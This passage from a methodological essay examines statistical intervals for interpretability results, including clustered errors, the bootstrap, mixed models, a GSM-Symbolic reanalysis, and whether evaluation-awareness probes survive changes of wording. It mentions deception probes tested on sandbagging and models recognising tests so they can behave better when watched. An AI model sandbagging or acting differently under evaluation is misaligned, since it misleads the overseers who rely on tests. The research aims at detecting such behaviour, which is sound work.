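where V is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two problems from the same template, estimated on other templates. In the running example, a ρ of 0.5 would widen 48% ± 14 to 48% ± 33. On both benchmarks this brought the coverage for single answers to between 93% and 98% when problems were concentrated in few sources. It worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, where the coverage was 76% with ten templates. The method also needs a pilot whose templates resemble those in the main experiment, and Qiu warns that a ρ estimated for one model may not hold for another.

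### Simpler intervals

For an average over many prompts, a researcher can do without resampling. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends a clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of prompts, s̄ is their average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts in the same cluster. If two prompts from one template both score above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within a template are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. For the five templates, the standard error rises from 7.1 to 15.4 points, and the interval becomes 18% to 78%.

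Miller found that the size of the correction varied a lot across real benchmarks. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one for DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger for RACE-H, another reading test.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Many interpretability statistics are complicated. For example, an AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one, and the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit is a ratio of two averages. The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for either one without a new formula.

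His recommendations rest on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many test sets are too small for this approximation. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy and counted how often each type of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal-theory interval contained it 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. With fewer questions, its coverage was lower, and the percentile bootstrap's coverage was also well below 95%.

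These methods fail when rates are low, as with Lindsey's 2 successes in 50 trials with his plainest detection question and 0 false alarms in 100 trials without injection.

| Method | 2 of 50 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal theory | −1% to 9% | 0% to 0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 10% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson interval | 1% to 13% | 0% to 4% |

Resampling a hundred zeros always gives a hundred zeros, so the bootstrap interval contains only zero, which wrongly implies that false alarms are impossible. The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is computed from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the results.

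Like the first bootstrap, the Wilson interval ignores the templates and treats prompts as independent. For 24 successes in 50, it gives 35% to 61%. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. Their main comparison somewhat favours that model because they generated the data from the distributions it assumes. In simulations with different distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-theory ones.

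The two papers mostly address different kinds of test sets. Miller's examples often contain thousands of questions in hundreds of clusters, and his formulas suit them. An interpretability experiment with 50 prompts built from five templates is closer to the cases that worry Bowyer and colleagues.

### Statistics for which the bootstrap misleads

In a resample of N prompts, each original prompt has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N of appearing at least once, which is about 63% for all but the smallest N. A resample of 50 prompts therefore contains about 32 different ones, some of them more than once. These repeats and omissions aren't a problem for an average, but other statistics can depend heavily on whether a particular prompt is present.

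The standard example of bootstrap failure is the largest value in a sample, for which Hesterberg says the bootstrap "fails altogether". The prompt with the highest score appears in about 63% of resamples, and the maximum of each of those resamples equals the observed maximum. No resample can have a higher maximum, even though new prompts could easily produce one.

Interpretability papers more often test an intervention at every layer and report the success rate at the best one. Suppose there are 30 layers, each with a true rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each with 50 prompts. If the observed rates varied independently across layers, the highest would be about 64% on average. Each bootstrap resample adds more noise to the observed rates, and the researcher takes the highest again, so the resampled maxima average about 70%. The resulting interval would almost always lie entirely above the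 true rate of 50%. Neighbouring layers usually behave alike, which makes the upward bias smaller but doesn't remove it. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and computing the rate and its interval on another.

A percentile interval can be misleading for the position of the best layer. If layers 12 and 20 have nearly equal rates, some resamples will put the peak at 12 and others at 20, and an interval from 12 to 20 would wrongly include all the layers between them. The share of resamples in which each layer has the highest rate is more informative. Peak layers in real probe experiments can be quite unstable, as a later section describes.

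Circuits are also sensitive to resampling, because an edge near the cutoff can easily drop out. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets, the circuits overlapped less (an average Jaccard index of 0.56) than circuits from newly generated datasets (0.79). Bootstrapped edge sets may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change on new prompts of the same kind, but they can still show which edges survive most resamples.

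### Rerunning the scoring or the whole pipeline

In an experiment with a direction or a probe, the researcher can resample only the scoring set and keep the direction fixed, or resample the contrast set as well and rebuild the direction each time. The first interval reflects uncertainty about how well this particular direction would do on other scoring prompts. The second also includes uncertainty about which direction the method would have produced from other contrast prompts.

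Whether to keep a probe fixed or rebuild it for each bootstrap resample depends on the claim. Someone who publishes a probe for others to use can keep it fixed, because users will get that exact probe. Someone who claims that a model represents deception along a direction that this method can find should rebuild it. This is usually practical for probes, because the researcher can save the activations once and refit the classifier thousands of times. Rerunning a circuit search takes far more computation.

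When rebuilding the probe, the researcher has to split the prompts into a contrast set and a scoring set before redrawing, then redraw from each set separately. If the redraw comes first, copies of the same prompt can end up in both sets, and the probe will score well on prompts it has already seen.

A small experiment with deception probes illustrates the fixed version. A researcher trained probes on 287 honest and deceptive role-playing dialogues released by Apollo Research, then tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to appear less capable. On five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probes usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27.

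To test whether the format of the answers contributed to this, the researcher took 912 sandbagging examples and replaced each response with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer. The AUROC of a probe that averaged activations over the whole response rose from 0.221 to 0.428, while that of a probe that averaged only the last four tokens fell from 0.577 to 0.385. The two changes differ by 0.400. The researcher then resampled the 912 examples 10,000 times, keeping the numbers of honest and deceptive examples constant, and computed all four AUROCs on the same examples each time. The 95% interval for the difference between the two changes was 0.350 to 0.448.

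The pairing was correct, and with 912 examples the interval leaves little doubt that the two ways of averaging respond differently on this material. But the researcher kept the trained probes fixed, so the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the 287 training dialogues. It also covers only one fixed sentence and one model. A different sentence, perhaps one with the answer at the beginning, might have changed the last-four-token result considerably.

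A control check had also failed earlier in the project. Before testing the probes on other datasets, the researcher had decided that a probe for the 8-billion-parameter model should reach an AUROC of at least 0.94 on held-out role-playing dialogues. It reached 0.9365, and the researcher reported the failure and continued. Different random splits of the same data had given AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97, so the small shortfall is weak evidence that something was wrong with the setup. Still, a bootstrap interval for the final result can't replace such a check. If the code had extracted the wrong activations, resampling the examples would have produced a narrow interval around a meaningless number.

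### Wordings nobody tried

Miller's formulas and the bootstrap both assume that the prompts were drawn at random from the target population. If five colleagues write one template each, the cluster bootstrap accounts for differences among the five templates, but not for kinds of wording that none of the colleagues thought of.

GPT-2 small scores 99.3% on the indirect-object task over 100,000 prompts, and treating those prompts as independent gives an interval of 99.25% to 99.35%. Wang and colleagues raised the model's error rate to 23.4% by adding a sentence to the prompts, an effect that resampling the original prompts could not have revealed.

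## How should an interval take several models into account?

An experiment on four models can support a claim about those four or about language models in general. If the claim is only about those four, the models are treated as fixed, and the interval covers how the result might change if the experiment were repeated on them with different prompts. A claim about language models in general treats the four as a sample, so the interval also has to cover how the result might change with a different choice of models.

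Suppose an intervention succeeds on 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of prompts in four models, with enough varied prompts that each rate is almost exact. The average for these four models is then 50%, with hardly any uncertainty. If we use that 50% as an estimate for language models in general, we have only four observations, so the t interval runs from 21% to 79%, and adding prompts would not narrow it.

### Why models are a poor sample

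Even that wide interval assumes that the researcher drew the four models independently and at random, which nobody does. Researchers use the models they can obtain and afford to run. Most interpretability methods need activations, which outsiders can get only for models whose developers publish the weights. The population of models also keeps changing, and readers often want to apply a general claim to models that nobody has trained yet.

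Models also come in families. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) tested 20 models, far more than most interpretability papers. But all 20 came from four developers (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta), and 14 of them formed seven pairs, each with a base model and a version of it further trained to follow instructions. The two models in a pair share most of what they learned, so testing both gives less independent evidence than testing two unrelated models.

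The formula that Qiu used to widen intervals for prompts from the same template also applies to models from the same family. If 20 models come in families of five, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of about seven independent models, because 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 6.7. Even different families aren't fully independent, because developers train on much of the same public text. Nobody knows the correlation for a typical interpretability measure, and a handful of models is too few to estimate it.

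With few models, an interval can usually support only a claim about those particular models. A researcher can still argue that the result should hold for other models, for instance because they have a similar architecture, but the interval does not support that argument.

### Two models on four templates

Even a comparison of two fixed models needs an interval, because which model scores higher can depend on the template. In the example below, each score is the percentage of prompts on which an intervention succeeds.

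| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A minus B | +40 | +20 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

If each score came from 100 prompts, the gap between the models would be at least 2.9 standard errors in every column. Four researchers, each using a different template, would therefore all publish significant results, two in favour of each model.

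To compare the models over all suitable templates, the researcher can treat the four differences as the data. Their standard deviation is 36.5 points, so the standard error of their mean is 36.5/√4, or 18.3 points. With four observations, the t interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, which gives 0 ± 58 points. The data are therefore compatible with a large advantage for either model. Treating all 400 prompts per model as independent would give 0 ± 7 points, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the two models are practically equal.

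Redrawing the four templates with replacement gives a percentile interval of −30 to 30, about half as wide as the t interval, as expected with so few clusters. Both intervals treat the models as fixed. If model A had been trained to refuse harmful requests and model B had not, neither would be an interval for the effect of refusal training, because the experiment has only one model of each kind.

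### Redrawing the models as well

A researcher with enough models can treat them as a sample and redraw them too. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes how to do this for any data in a table with two sets of cases, such as customers and films. With models and templates, it works as follows:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each template.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement.
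3. Draw as many columns as the table has, with replacement and independently of the rows.
4. Keep the scores where the drawn rows and columns meet. If the draw includes a model twice and a template three times, their shared score appears six times.
5. Recompute the headline rate, and repeat from step 2 several thousand times.

Owen's example was a set of 100 million film ratings from Netflix. Ratings of the same film tend to be alike, as do ratings from the same customer. An ordinary bootstrap resamples individual ratings as if they were independent, so it understates the films' contribution to the variance of the average by a factor of about 56,200. When every model answers every prompt, the same bootstrap understates the models' contribution by a factor of roughly the number of prompts.

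The pigeonhole bootstrap is only approximately right, and no simple alternative is exact. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that no resampling method in a broad class gives a consistent estimate of the variance of the average in such a table. A correct estimate adds the variation between rows to the variation between columns and subtracts a term for the residual, which both already contain. The result is sometimes negative, but a bootstrap variance never is, because it is the variance of actual numbers, so the two cannot always agree. The proof covers methods whose draws don't depend on the scores. McCullagh thought it very unlikely that a method of the other kind he considered would do better, but he couldn't prove it.

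McCullagh's formulas also show how large the error is. Redrawing rows and columns shrinks the models' contribution to the variance by a factor of (M − 1)/M, where M is the number of models, and shrinks the templates' contribution in the same way. It also roughly triples the residual's contribution, which here includes the template-by-model interaction. To see what this means in practice, suppose that success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points between models and 15 between templates, with another 20 points of residual variation in each cell of the table. For an average over 20 templates, the formulas give the following standard deviations in points:

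| | 3 models | 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| True value, with models and templates both sampled | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| Redraw models and templates (pigeonhole) | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| Redraw templates, keep the models | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Redraw single scores | 3.8 | 1.3 |

With 30 models, the pigeonhole bootstrap is almost exactly right. Redrawing only the templates gives smaller values because it treats the models as fixed, and those values are nearly correct in both columns if the question is about those models alone. Redrawing single scores is wrong whether or not the models are treated as fixed.

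With three models, the interval built from the pigeonhole figure of 10.7 is much too narrow, although the figure itself doesn't look far off. If the templates contribute little, the 95% percentile interval runs from the lowest model's score to the highest. This is because each extreme turns up in one resample out of 27, or 3.7%, and the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. Three models drawn at random from a symmetric population would all fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval would cover that average only 75% of the time, even before accounting for model families or shared training data.

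When models and templates barely differ and nearly all the variation is residual, the pigeonhole bootstrap can overestimate the variance threefold, which makes the interval about 1.7 times too wide. Owen suggests accepting an interval that is slightly too wide, because the alternatives can be far too narrow.

Many interpretability experiments cross models with templates and with items. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend the method to three or more factors. They give each model, template and item its own random weight, with a mean and variance of 1, instead of redrawing them. Each score's weight is the product of its three factor weights, and the researcher computes the headline rate from the weighted scores. This roughly triples the contribution of two-factor interactions to the estimated variance and multiplies the contribution of the three-factor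 interaction by seven. If the models, templates and items each differ enough from one another, the interactions are too small by comparison for this inflation to matter.

### Adding and subtracting clusters

Economists often handle crossed data with a formula called multiway clustering, which needs no resampling. It extends the clustered standard error that Miller recommends:

SE² = SE²(clustered by model) + SE²(clustered by template) − SE²(unclustered)

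Each score here is the average for one model on one template. The term clustered by model covers pairs of scores from the same model, and the term clustered by template covers pairs from the same template. Both terms include the variation of each single score, so the formula subtracts it once. If the table listed a score for each prompt instead, the subtracted term would have to cluster prompts that share both a model and a template.

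The formula follows the same logic as McCullagh's unbiased estimate and, like it, can give a negative number, which a variance can't be. For the average of all eight scores in the two-model example, it gives 0 + 25 − 43.75 = −18.75. This happens because models A and B have identical averages, so the formula registers no variation between models, although two models are far too few to show that models in general don't vary. Software can replace negative parts with zero, which makes the result usable but adds no information. McCullagh shows that such failures become extremely rare when the table has many rows and many columns, so the formula is a reasonable choice for 30 models on 30 templates.

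### Mixed-effects regression

The remaining method is the mixed model that Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommended for psychology experiments. For an experiment that compares success with and without steering, a researcher might fit

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × steering + model + template + item,

where "steering" is 1 with steering and 0 without. The coefficient b₁ is the quantity that the researcher wants to know. The model, template and item terms are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from normal distributions. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, introduced psychologists to regressions of this kind and used simulations to compare them with older methods, such as averaging over the words and testing only across participants. A companion paper in the same journal issue, *Examples of mixed-effects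 modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008), extends the approach to outcomes that are either successes or failures.

A mixed-effects regression handles missing combinations well and can adjust for prompt properties such as length, but the researcher has to include the right terms. The equation above assumes steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every model and template. If the effect varies, the researcher has to add random effects for that variation (random slopes), or the interval will be too narrow. In the two-model example, a regression with a template effect but no template-by-model interaction would give a margin close to the misleading ±7 points.

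Three models also provide little information about a population of models. If the observed standard deviation between them is 20 percentage points, the 95% interval for the population standard deviation runs from 10 to 126 points, although a percentage can't have a standard deviation above 50. With 30 models and the same observed standard deviation, the interval runs from 16 to 27. A researcher with three models can instead treat them as fixed effects, keep the random effects for templates and items, and limit the claim to those three models.

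| Method | How it treats models | What it assumes | With 3 models | With 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw templates only | Fixed | Templates represent their population | Suitable, if there are enough templates | Suitable for claims about those 30 |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | Sampled | Many independent models and templates | Much too narrow | Suitable |
| Multiway clustering | Sampled | Many independent models and templates | Unreliable, sometimes negative | Suitable, if there are also many templates |
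| Mixed-effects regression | Either | The right terms, with normal random effects | Suitable with models as fixed effects | Suitable, and can include a term for families |

The last column assumes that the 30 models are reasonably independent. If they come from five families, a researcher who wants to generalise to new families should resample whole families, which again leaves a small sample.

### GSM-Symbolic revisited

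Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression to reanalyse a well-known behavioural result from Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose paper introduced GSM-Symbolic, the collection of maths problems that Qiu drew on. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from an older school maths benchmark into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, which they took as evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning.

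Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the openly available models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the 100 originals and the 5,000 variants. For each one they fitted a separate regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + variant effect + template

The variant effect applies only to variants, and the template term is a random effect. To get an interval, they resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times, keeping each template's original and all its variants together, and refitted the regression each time. They therefore treated the language models as fixed and the questions as a sample.

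Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, but the drop was statistically significant for only eight. After a correction for running 20 tests, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much less common than the original paper implied.

Their analysis doesn't fully support that conclusion. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, and each model answered each original question only once, so the individual changes are imprecise. Judging by the p-values, the margin of error was typically 7 or 8 points. The 12 models without a significant drop still lost an average of 2.7 points, and the average loss across all 20 models was 5.3 points.

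The agreement among 19 models does not settle the matter in favour of Mirzadeh and colleagues either. If we treat the changes as 20 independent observations, the average drop is 5.3 ± 2.2 points. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, and if those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would show a drop. In the extreme case, where the same questions cause the same errors in every model, 20 models would give little more information than one, and the margin would stay near 7 or 8 points. A single regression for all 20 models, with random effects for how much the drop varies between models and between templates, could estimate where the margin falls between these two extremes.

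The variant questions also contain larger numbers than the originals, a difference that Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged not to be a significant issue. When Długosz and colleagues added the size of the numbers to the regression, the variant effect stopped being significant in four of the eight models.

They then changed the wording around the questions. Every prompt begins with eight solved examples, and they rewrote those solutions in four ways: in plainer language, under headings such as "Given" and "To find", as short Python functions, and as Python functions with the same headings. They tested only the eight models with significant drops:

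| Format of the solved examples | Average change on variants | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −9.2 points | 8 of 8 |
| Plainer language | −4.0 points | 2 of 8 |
| Language with headings | −3.2 points | 1 of 8 |
| Python | +0.4 points | 1 of 8 |
| Python with headings | −1.3 points | 0 of 8 |

For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the new formats. For phi-2, it persisted in both natural-language formats but disappeared in both Python formats. Długosz and colleagues suggest that phi-2 has trouble with arithmetic, because an interpreter does the calculation in the Python formats.

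Some of the shrinkage in the table would have occurred even if the format made no difference. The eight models were chosen because they had large drops in the original format, and part of those drops was probably chance, which a new run would not reproduce. Counting significant results also exaggerates the contrast between formats. Mathstral-7B lost 6.9 points in the original format and 4.3 in plainer language. Only the first drop was significant, but the 2.6-point difference between them could easily be chance. A regression testing whether the format matters would need a term for how the variant effect changes with format. Running the other 12 models in all the formats would have removed the selection problem.

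The regression also added uncertainty. Długosz and colleagues first used the standard shortcut, which fits the regression once and assumes that the estimates are normally distributed. Across the study, the shortcut and the bootstrap gave different significance results for 14 of 132 estimates, 11 of which were significant only with the shortcut. Some of the single fits had failed to converge, meaning that the software couldn't find a stable solution. The bootstrap avoided most of these failures, but for one model only 1,207 of the 2,000 refits converged cleanly.

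### Trends across a few models

Papers often plot a score against model size and report a correlation. Each model is then one data point, however many prompts it answered. Four models can be ranked by score in 24 ways, of which one matches their order by size and one reverses it. A perfect rank correlation in either direction arises by chance one time in twelve, so a two-sided rank test on four models can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

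The ordinary correlation coefficient, r, requires similar caution:

| Number of models | Smallest r that is significant at 5% | 95% interval around an observed r of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

These figures assume independent models and normally distributed scores. Resampling the models doesn't help with so few points. About a third of resamples from four models contain only two different models, and a correlation computed from two points with different scores is always 1 or −1.

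Resampling the prompts while keeping the models fixed tests only whether the trend among these particular models would hold on other prompts. This is still worth doing, because in the dispute over whether evaluation awareness grows with model size, a change of framing was enough to reverse the sign of the trend.

Models of different sizes from one family usually share an architecture and much of their training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well, but any trend may be peculiar to that family. If a researcher pools several families and the largest models all come from one developer, a correlation with size may only reflect how that developer trains its models. It is safer to estimate the slope against size within each family and treat each slope as one data point. If size had no effect and the families were independent, five slopes would all have the same sign about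 6% of the time, and six slopes about 3%.

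## Do probe results survive a change of prompts?

The trend with model size that changed sign when the framing changed comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Safety researchers want to measure it because a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. Several groups have measured it with nearly the same probe, so it is the best-documented case of how much a probe result depends on prompts.

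### How researchers build and score the direction

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, set out the recipe that later studies follow. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta:

1. Write a question such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" with the options (A) Yes and (B) No.
2. Run the model on the question twice, once with each answer filled in, and save the activations at the answer letter in every layer.
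3. Do this for about 200 questions. In each layer, subtract the average activation for the answers that indicate deployment (ordinary use) from the average for those that indicate testing, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Run the model on a separate scoring set. Project each token's activation onto the direction and average over the tokens, which gives one score per prompt.
5. Compute the AUROC in every layer and report the best one.

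The scoring set is usually the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark. Half of them represent tests and half represent deployment.

Nguyen and colleagues tried six contrast sets on this one model, and the best AUROC for each set ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The highest value came from a set built from the scoring benchmark. The yes/no questions above reached 0.816, and "Truthful Statements", a set whose name suggests a different concept, reached 0.795.

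Later studies often report the distance from chance instead of the AUROC:

score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.7 and one of 0.3 both give a score of 0.2. Researchers ignore the sign of the difference because they build the direction from answer letters but apply it to whole prompts, so they can't predict which side the test prompts should fall on.

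### Two trends with opposite signs

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the recipe to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from four families: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS. The paper reports 15 models but lists only ten sizes across these families. The score rose with size. They describe the rise as a power law and suggest using it to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. Noël gives the correlation with size as +0.600, so size accounts for only 36% of the variation between models, a weak basis for a forecast.

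Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen 2.5 family out of their main analysis, saying that its scores followed an anomalous pattern and that other researchers had found signs of benchmark problems in its training data. Contamination is a legitimate worry, but they excluded Qwen after seeing the results, and their appendix shows that its score did not rise with model size. In a forum post about the paper, they still name Qwen and Llama as the families they set out to study. They kept Gemma 3 27B in the analysis, although it was also an outlier, with its peak at layer 3.

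Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes per family and included Qwen:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Best AUROC | Position of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.33, 0.96, 0.97, 0.56, 0.02, 0.03 |
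| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.89, 0.98, 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.38, 0.43 |

Noël describes this as a trend of the opposite sign. Manek says more cautiously that the score falls with size in Gemma 2 and goes up and down in Qwen 2.5. In Manek's figures, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size is about −0.55 over all 11 models, but only −0.12 within Qwen. Even if the models were independent, the 95% interval around −0.55 would run from −0.87 to 0.07. Without the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma, the overall correlation shrinks to about −0.20.

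The two studies disagree less than their opposite signs suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only generation of models that both groups ran, and their results for it agree. Both found no steady rise with size and late peaks in some of the models, and both put the 32-billion-parameter model's peak at layer 2. Both groups also built their directions from the same 203 question pairs and scored them on the same 400 prompts, so different contrast questions can't explain the opposite signs, but the choice of models or details of how each group presented the prompts could.

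*Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an unsigned blog post, identifies one such detail, which is whether the prompt tells the model to guess if a text came from testing or deployment. Nguyen and colleagues included this instruction when they built the direction but not when they scored it, while Chaudhary and colleagues included it both times. The blogger tried all four combinations on Gemma 3 models. Including the instruction when building the direction lowered the AUROC for the 1-billion-parameter model, but it substantially raised the AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model and moved that model's best layer from the first to a late one. The effect of the prompt template therefore depended on the model, even within the standard recipe, though the evidence comes from a small, informal experiment.

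Chaudhary and colleagues found something similar when they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two. They suggest that the default suits the model best because the developers optimised that template. Even if so, part of the score depends on text that has nothing to do with tests.

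### The same tasks in 36 pairs of framings

Noël pairs each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings, giving 36 pairs that differ only in the wording around identical tasks. Unlike the method above, this one uses no answer letters. For each pair, the direction is the average activation on the tasks in the evaluation framing minus the average on the same tasks in the deployment framing.

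The three pairs below share an evaluation framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is watching the session. Only the deployment framing changes:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
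| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could reasonably have picked any of the three. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. Correlations over four models look more dramatic than the underlying scores. In the last row, for example, the score drops between the two smallest models and is flat after that.

The directions also depended on the framing. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks, their cosine was 0.9995. For directions built from different pairs of framings, the cosine averaged 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees.

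The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks, because every prompt in a condition contains the same framing text, and a single task was enough to recover nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.9925). Manek's question pairs vary more, and a single pair gave a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. The figure of 0.375 is more informative. Random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the 36 directions have something in common. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all of them, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. The common part could represent being tested, or something else that the evaluation framings share, such as a formal tone.

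Noël then divided the variance of the scores among models, framings, blocks of items and their interactions. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. In Manek's results, the best and worst of these four models are 0.102 apart. When Noël averaged each model's score over all 36 pairs of framings, the gap was 0.023.

The models' small share of the variance doesn't by itself prove that the probe is bad. All four models belong to the same family and generation, so they may be about equally aware of tests, and even a perfect probe would then find little variance between them. But a ranking from a single pair of framings would then depend mostly on wording. The generalizability coefficient (explained in a later section) for such a ranking is only 0.018.

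Published descriptions of the method leave several choices open, such as which layers count towards the maximum, whether to drop tokens that are only spaces, whether to shorten long prompts, and how the prompt file marks line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline that all fit the published description and added version to the analysis as another factor. Version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component, including wording. During the project, a different line-break character alone had reversed the sign of a headline result, because it changed how the models split the text into tokens.

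### What other model families add

The main analysis in Noël's single-author preprint uses four models. In an early version of one analysis, Noël moved a cutoff after seeing the data, which reversed the conclusion. Noël discloses this, and the final argument doesn't use the new cutoff.

Noël later repeated the design on two other families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The second comes from a different developer, which makes it the better check:

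| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Pairs with a positive correlation | Variance due to the model | Template-by-model variance relative to item-by-model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 21 of 36 | 0.8% | 13.4 times |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 24 of 36 | 3.2% | 7.7 times |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 30 of 36 | 13.1% | 2.1 times |

Both positive and negative correlations appeared in every family, so the main finding holds up, but the size of the effect did not carry over. In OLMo-2, the models' share of the variance was 16 times as large as in Qwen2.5, and five of the six framings gave a rising trend. The 0.8% therefore describes the Qwen2.5 models with these framings, not probes in general. Most correlations were positive in each case, which mildly supports the idea that the score tends to rise with model size. However, the 36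 pairs share only 12 framings, so they are far from independent.

Noël attributes the disagreement between Chaudhary et al. and Manek to the choice of wording, because both published correlations lie within the range of the 36 pairs. That conclusion goes too far, since both papers used the same question pairs. The experiment shows that wording can reverse the trend in a fixed set of models, but not that it did so in these two papers. The difference in models explains the disagreement at least as well.

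### How high a meaningless direction can score

The 400 scoring prompts make high scores easy to get, because format separates the multiple-choice tests from the user requests. To measure how well, Noël trained a classifier that saw only which of 725 words occurred in a prompt. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed towards a test, and words such as "write" and "message" towards deployment.

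The word classifier had an advantage over the probes because it learned from the scoring set's labels. Its result still shows that any direction responding to the multiple-choice format will score well on this set, even if it has nothing to do with being tested.

To find out how high such a direction can score, Noël used a content-free control, which repeats the measurement with a direction that carries no information about the concept. Noël took the question pairs that Manek had released and chose at random, for each pair, which answer counts as "testing". If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, the control direction is

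d = [s₁(a₁ − b₁) + s₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + sₙ(aₙ − bₙ)] / n,

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The questions, layers and scoring prompts stay the same, and only the meaning is gone. Noël drew 200 such directions for each model. Manek's code contains two ways of placing the prompts, in the system instructions or in the user's message, without a record of which one produced the published figures, so Noël ran both.

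On average, the meaningless directions used as a control reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores across the four Qwen2.5 models and two placements. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's published score of 0.211 was two standard deviations above the control average of 0.148 with one placement, but barely above the average of 0.206 with the other. The 7-billion-parameter model's published score of 0.190 was below the control average with both placements. One model's score was two standard deviations above the control average with the system placement, and two other models' scores were with the user placement, so no model exceeded the control by that margin with both.

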